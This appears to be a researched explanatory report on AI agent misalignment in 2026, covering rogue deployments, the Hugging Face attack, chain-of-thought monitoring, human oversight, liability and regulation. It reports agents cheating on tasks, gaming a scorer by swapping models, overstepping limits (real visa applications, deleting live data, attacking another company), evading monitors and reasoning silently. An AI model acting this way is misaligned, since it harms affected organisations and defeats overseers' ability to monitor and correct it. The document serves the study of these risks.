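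The agents could take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for had access to, set up machines to run more agents on it, and hide this from a casual look. They were much worse at strategy and stealth. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned Claude, and wrote up 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting round the company's monitoring. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which were which. Some agents disguised suspicious commands in ways that made them stand out more. In a separate test of messy, self-directed work, Claude Opus 4.7 got $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as it could, and made nothing over four runs.

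**Motive.** On very hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or to look as if they had. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Agents often have a limited computing budget, so a rogue deployment could help them finish by giving them more computing power. In one case, Opus 4.6 had instructions to use GPT-3.5 through a particular account but found that the account had run out of credit. Having noted that the scorer would check only its outputs, it searched online for a free model to use instead.

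METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment like the blackmail test, so its evidence for motive is mainly cheating and the 44 incidents in its catalogue. This evidence supports a narrow motive, such as getting more computing power for the current task, which gives an agent no reason to keep a secret deployment running long after the task is done.

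Monitoring at the four companies caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. Rein disabled or fooled the monitors at Anthropic with modest effort. But he could plan in private, and METR concluded that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes. At the time, the most capable models could not do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, so they could not plan in private as he had. Rein estimated that a deeply misaligned Claude might get away with individual actions but would be caught within days, or at most weeks, if it tried anything substantial.

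METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to rise substantially "in the coming months".

METR is open about the report's limits. Any company could have dropped out without METR disclosing it, so readers can't know whether others did. Companies could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the removal greatly affected its conclusions. METR depends on good relations with these companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor important to the assessment. However, no company could veto the whole report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. These terms make the report a poor guide to which company is safest, but they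 are less of a problem for its main finding, which was not flattering to any of them.

The Hugging Face attack, four months later, fits the finding about motive almost exactly, since the agents were trying to pass a test. It also suggests that METR's finding about means was already becoming outdated, since hundreds of agents coordinated for days. But they were still not stealthy, and they lasted that long largely because the people who saw the warning signs did not understand them.

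METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026. No second report appears to have come out by early December, although METR has published two narrower reviews of Anthropic's own risk report from August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on that document, and Anthropic could veto the review's publication. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) drew on much more private data. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Neither review covers the four companies, so the best evidence about rogue deployments describes models that are now nine months old.

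### How serious people think the risk is

The safety report takes the most cautious position: the likelihood of losing control is uncertain, but the consequences could be extremely severe. Some of the experts it cites consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report, published in February, judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, partly because agents "reliably fail on longer tasks", a reason that is much weaker now.

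In a 2025 paper, "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks", Bengio and colleagues went further. They argued that the usual ways of training agents, which teach them to imitate people or earn their approval, could produce systems that deceive people and protect themselves. They proposed instead building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. It could also check the actions of agents. The difficulty is that a system that only answers questions would have to compete commercially with agents, which companies buy because they carry out tasks.

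Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, argued in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (2025) that the more control people give an AI agent, the greater the risk to people. Their argument applies even to agents without hidden aims. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. An automated response would have had no such check. They oppose developing agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, and favor systems in which people retain some control. This rule is sensible for missiles but may come too late for software, because coding agents already write and run code routinely, limited only by their sandbox and permissions.

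The best-known sceptics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that ability does not automatically bring power. To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned system would need control over something important, and organisations rarely give such control to a system that hasn't proved reliable in less important work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which leaves time to learn. They also think people have many ways to control AI without perfecting its aims, such as audits, restricted permissions and fail-safes, and they want governments to focus on making society resilient.

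Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony from a US Senate hearing in September about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

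In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who objects to the word "rogue", argues that basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack. Khlaaf says talk of the agents' autonomy or intent is a convenient distraction that lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

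Khlaaf is probably right that ordinary precautions would have stopped it. But that is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, whose optimism relies on organisations taking such precautions. OpenAI knows as much about these systems as anyone, yet it neglected the precautions when testing hacking ability. A hospital or a water company in a hurry may not do better.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead METR's report and then investigated the attack, takes it much more seriously. She wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". The Peak quotes her as calling it "far more severe" than any misalignment incident made public before. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* suggests that clear warnings may become rarer because more capable systems may be savvier. It adds that the agents happened to choose a target that could defend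 itself, and that a similar swarm might have done far more damage at a bank or a hospital. 80,000 Hours thinks loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years.

Cotra's description of the severity is well supported, since no earlier public case involved hundreds of agents attacking another company. The prediction about warnings is harder to assess. Warnings have continued since July as smaller incidents have come to light, but some arrived late because OpenAI took months to discover some of its own incidents.

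### Why researchers treat the risk as central now

People worried about losing control of machines long before anyone could build a machine that might escape it. Agents now write the first draft of a large share of the code on GitHub and have access to email, databases and payment systems. Researchers still lack dependable ways to specify an agent's goals, verify which goals it is actually pursuing, and correct the agent.

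It is hard to specify an agent's aim because part of it comes from training, where a faulty score can reward cheating. Verification has become harder as models have improved, because they often recognise tests and now finish most of the tasks that evaluators have the resources to build. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Ritika Verma (2026) argues that AI companies moved quickly to lock their agents in after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the agents can do.

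Trying to correct a model can also backfire. The safety report warns that when developers penalise a model for evading oversight, it may learn to produce outputs that get past the monitor while it continues to misbehave. To developers, this can look as if the correction worked.

Automating AI research makes all three problems more urgent. At the Senate hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, said that the leading laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies putting "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs". If an agent with a faulty aim designs the training of the next model, it could pass that fault on, and the developers might have nothing reliable to compare the new model with.

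### From overreach to catastrophe

None of the 2026 incidents came close to the fourth case. According to the safety report, an AI system would need the abilities to get there, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the chance. The Singapore Consensus describes the existing evidence as covering specific component abilities, and does not conclude from it that current systems could cause a full loss of control. The table lists those components.

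| What an agent would need | Evidence so far | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to break rules knowingly | METR's catalogue and the Hugging Face transcripts | How often it happens in ordinary use |
| Long work without help | About a week of human work, on tasks a program can check | Months of work with no reliable feedback |
| Money and computers of its own | Good results at obtaining computing power in 2025 tests, but trouble with identity checks; no profit from $5,000 in 2026 | Paying its own way for long |
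| Copies of itself elsewhere | One laboratory study, with files that researchers presented as the model's own weights | Taking real weights from a well-defended company |
| Concealment during an investigation | Close to guessing on Rein's strategies in early 2026 | How the latest models would do |
| Survival against a determined effort to stop it | METR's judgement that agents were far from able | Any direct test |
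| An aim that lasts beyond one task | No known case of a serious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios | Whether long-running agents with memory would develop one |

The first two rows have changed the most. Agents knowingly break rules on real systems, and the length of the tasks they can finish has been doubling every few months. The rows on concealment and survival matter most to whether people could recover control, and the evidence there is reassuring but old. The last row shows how the summer's agents differ from those in the instrumental convergence argument. Agents whose only goal is to pass a test have no use for power once the test is over, although a group of them did considerable damage while trying to pass.

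The steps towards loss of control are not independent. Better planning would help an agent earn money, hide from investigators and survive a shutdown, so an advance that makes one of these likely may do the same for the others. If an agent needed six further abilities and had an even chance of acquiring each, its chance of having all six could therefore be higher than the 1 in 64 found by multiplying the separate chances.

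Agents also get many tries. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day, and each has a one in 100 million chance of starting a rogue deployment, the company should expect three or four a year. Most early attempts would probably fail clumsily, which gives developers a chance to fix the cause, as long as somebody recognises the failure as an attempted rogue deployment.

A small rogue deployment inside an AI company is therefore a present risk, and events in the summer came close to being an example. To survive on outside computers, agents would need several abilities that nobody has shown them to have together. Published forecasts for lasting loss of control, such as one to ten years, are judgements, and no measurement yet supports a date. Repeating Rein's test on current models would reduce the uncertainty more than further argument would. If current models can pick out the strategies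 that work, the main reason METR gave for reassurance in the spring no longer holds.

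## Supervision, permissions and responsibility

Most of the safeguards that companies use with agents are older than language models. System administrators developed them for human colleagues, who also misread instructions, make mistakes and occasionally steal. The safeguards don't depend on knowing why an agent acts, so they help against both mistakes and misalignment.

### Ordinary safeguards

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent | Cost in speed |
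|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: only the access a task needs | Damage to everything else | Misuse of the access the agent does need | Setting it up, and a stop whenever a task needs something new |
| Separate test and production systems | Errors in testing that reach customers | Errors after release | Keeping a second copy and moving each change across |
| Reversible actions and backups | Permanent loss of data | Harm from anything that has left the company, such as stolen records | Storage, and a delay before some actions take effect |
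| Human approval of consequential steps | Harm that a reviewer recognises in time | Harm from steps that look routine | The agent waits for a person |
| Logs and monitoring | Long-running trouble and repeat incidents | Harm done in seconds | Little, unless a monitor must clear each action first |

Under least privilege, an agent that handles refunds can read billing records and issue refunds up to a limit, but it can't delete anything. Such a restriction is much stronger than an instruction such as Lemkin's freeze, because an agent with no access to a live database can't delete it, however it interprets its instructions. As the PocketOS deletion showed, administrators also have to keep other credentials out of an agent's reach.

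Companies often grant agents too much access because narrow access can delay work. An agent that needs a locked folder overnight, for example, has to wait until someone arrives to open it. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. If an agent can read private records, receive emails from strangers and send messages, an attacker could use prompt injection to make it send out the records. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises people to avoid it.

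Testing an agent on a copy of a system protects the real system only if the agent can't reach it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department did not process any of them.

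A delay can make some irreversible actions reversible. A company can hold an agent's outgoing emails for ten minutes, or collect its payments and release them in the evening, so somebody has time to cancel a bad one. Railway, for example, extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to the route the PocketOS agent had used.

Monitoring only helps if an alert reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to stop the agent. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the test continue. Automatic blocking doesn't depend on a person responding, but it slows the agent down. If a monitor takes two seconds to clear each tool call, an agent that makes 300 calls needs ten extra minutes.

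### Why approval weakens with scale

Human approval works badly when nearly every request is harmless, because few people keep reading carefully after a long run of safe requests. If an employee reviews 400 requests a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one arrives about once a working week, after the employee has correctly approved roughly 2,000 others.

Problems with human oversight of software predate AI agents. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but the habit makes it easier to miss a warning that matters. In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argued that people generally can't do what these policies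 expect of them and that a nominal human check can make a faulty system look legitimate.

Agents can also act too fast for a person to read every action. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days of the July attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That averages about one action every 12 seconds.

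Experienced users of Claude Code turn off step-by-step approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but most interruptions don't prevent an accident. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give Claude harder jobs that need more input.

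Complex work gets less supervision than simple work. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the tool calls Anthropic's business customers made on the simplest tasks and 67% of those on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

One answer is to ask for approval only when an action can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that this applies to 0.8% of actions, so a supervisor would check about eight in every 1,000. But an agent may fail to identify which actions need approval. The PocketOS agent deleted live data after mistaking it for test data, and an agent that makes this mistake may not ask first. The software that carries out the deletion is better placed to require confirmation, because it can check which data are live.

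Anthropic argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence from hospitals also supports it. Anthropic's alternative, having people watch agents and intervene, may suit programming better than other work. Anthropic notes that people can test software before releasing it, while checking an agent's medical or financial work may take as much expertise as doing it.

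### Reading a model's reasoning

People can't read everything an agent does, so companies also use models to monitor it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one model reviews an agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes while planning them. The reasoning can reveal a problem that isn't obvious from the action. If the billing agent writes "the tests only check February" before it adds an exception for February, a monitor can see that the exception is meant to pass the tests, although the edit alone might look like an ordinary fix.

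OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Earlier that year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended the method but warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

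The warning now looks justified. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reports results from AISI's pre-release tests of models. Many of the properties that make a model possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

The clearest result is that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was an estimated six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

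AISI's result weakens the reassurance METR gave in the spring, which relied partly on models having to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. But the result doesn't show that any model can silently plan a rogue deployment, which is a different task from silently solving a maths problem.

OpenAI studied the cause in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well models reason silently, without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what they write in one. Silent reasoning improved with better *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by *perplexity*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved silent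 reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. A developer can stop rewarding a bad habit, but few companies will want to give up better pretraining, which is one of the main ways to make a model more useful. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish how perplexity relates to silent reasoning in their own models, as OpenAI has done.

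Monitors can still look at an agent's actions, and researchers can examine a model's internal activity, but neither yet replaces a readable plan. AISI wrote in a letter to the British prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

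### Who answers for an agent's acts

The best-known early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a chatbot. In 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It wrongly replied that customers could claim the discount after travelling. The airline later suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal that hears small claims rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning applies at least as well to agents that issue refunds themselves.

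Contract law already had a similar rule. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by nearly every American state, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A company therefore can't escape a bad deal just by showing that its agent made it alone.

A California law in force since January 2026 goes further. A company sued over harm involving an AI system it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

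American courts have also begun to consider whose permission an agent needs. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent buys things on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, reasoning that the agent had permission from its users to enter their accounts, but not from Amazon. An appeals court soon paused the order.

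Dividing the blame among several companies is harder. The PocketOS deletion involved PocketOS, Anthropic, Railway and the maker of Cursor, and each could point to something another had done. Contracts between such companies often limit what the supplier has to pay. Criminal law also fits agents poorly, because American law on breaking into computers generally requires that someone intended the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack on Hugging Face.

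Courts will need evidence of what an agent did and why, so the loss of readable reasoning is a legal problem as well as a technical one. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that AI people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize.

A revised European Union directive on defective products applies to software, including AI, released from 9 December 2026. A person who proves that a defective product caused harm won't have to prove negligence. The directive covers the destruction of personal data but not of data used for professional purposes, so it would not have helped PocketOS.

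### The EU's rules and the guidance for agents

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. It regulates the models inside them and the uses people make of them, on this timetable:

- **August 2025:** Obligations began for developers of general-purpose models. Those with the most capable models have to assess serious risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents.
- **August 2026:** The European Commission gained the power to enforce those obligations with fines.
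- **December 2027:** Rules begin for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them from August 2026.
- **August 2028:** Rules begin for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

An agent that ranks job applicants will therefore need a human supervisor who can understand it, overrule it and stop it. The Act also requires such systems to help supervisors stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. An agent that buys office chairs won't fall under these rules. The distinction works well for software with one purpose, but an office agent could handle invoices one day and sort job applications the next, and its owner might not notice that different rules now applied.

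Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It tells companies to assess and limit the risks at the outset, make named people responsible, add technical controls, and train users. It also tells them to choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and to check that this oversight stays effective over time. The framework is voluntary, but existing law still applies to companies that ignore it.

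The American standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026, which includes work on identity and authorisation. If an agent logs in with an employee's password and deletes a database, the records show only that the employee deleted it. An agent with its own identity leaves a separate record, and an administrator can cancel its access without locking out the employee. Hoefer reports that in October NIST and two security agencies added voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training of advanced models.

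### Compulsory reports and outside investigations

Most of the proposals that followed the summer's incidents would make companies disclose more. InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026) describes a US bill from June, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them or face fines of up to $2 million. The bill covers attempts to evade control, gain unauthorised access or resist being switched off, even if they cause no damage.

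A seven-day reporting deadline would have changed little about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI disclosed it the day after discovering its own role. The deadline might have mattered more for the German wiki. If outside researchers are right that OpenAI's staff found the agents there around 22 June, a report would have been due by 29 June, 12 days before the break-in. But OpenAI might have judged the wiki edits too minor to report, so reporting rules need to define an incident clearly and include near misses.

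The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process, according to Hoefer. Congress has moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had yet reached the floor of the House. The bills include the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most advanced models, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). OpenAI supports compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

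METR wants companies to log every incident and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. For a deeper investigation, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This is far more access than OpenAI gave the outside team that studied the Hugging Face attack. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

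A bill introduced in November would create a permanent review board for cyber and AI incidents and set safeguards for agents that the federal government uses, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A permanent board wouldn't have to negotiate its terms with each company after something went wrong.

There are some good arguments for voluntary cooperation. Agencies can publish guidance within days, while a law may take years and be out of date when it passes. AISI and METR already test unreleased models with the companies' consent. A company that fears a fine may also write fewer frank internal notes or have its lawyers approve everything in them. American aviation has partly solved this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator usually waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional.

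The main weakness of voluntary disclosure is that companies decide what to reveal. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argue that companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents. The groups ask for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. Requiring companies to report serious incidents seems justified even if detailed safety standards are premature, because a short report costs far less than an audit and other companies can learn from it.

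### Slowing down together

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, 1,171 people working at leading AI companies warn that automated AI research could make models improve faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

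The statement asks for the ability to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, and doesn't specify the tools. To be useful, those tools would have to let each company verify that its rivals had slowed down too, preferably without exposing trade secrets.

On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected that predictions of doom and centralised regulation were themselves more dangerous, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Other critics suspected leading companies of trying to change the rules because they were falling behind competitors, but this motive doesn't easily explain why so many individual researchers signed, including Meta's chief scientist. Costly rules can still protect large companies from small ones, which is a reason to apply them only to developers of the most capable models.

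Competition law is a more practical obstacle. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, and a good purpose may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that the ban protected public safety. An agreement between AI companies to delay new models could face the same problem unless the government required or authorised it. Sharing safety research and designing ways to measure progress are less risky. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement but would like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

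On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", for the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Britain will chair the group in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four parts: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good. AISI will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

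Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham intends to seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated British AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. An international deal would reduce the fear that strict countries will lose business to lax ones, but G20 declarations aren't usually binding, and waiting for one leaves Britain without a dedicated law. Governments could introduce incident reporting and independent checks fairly soon. It would be much harder to keep a promise that people will always be able to tell when AI is going wrong, because AISI's tests show that models are becoming harder to monitor.
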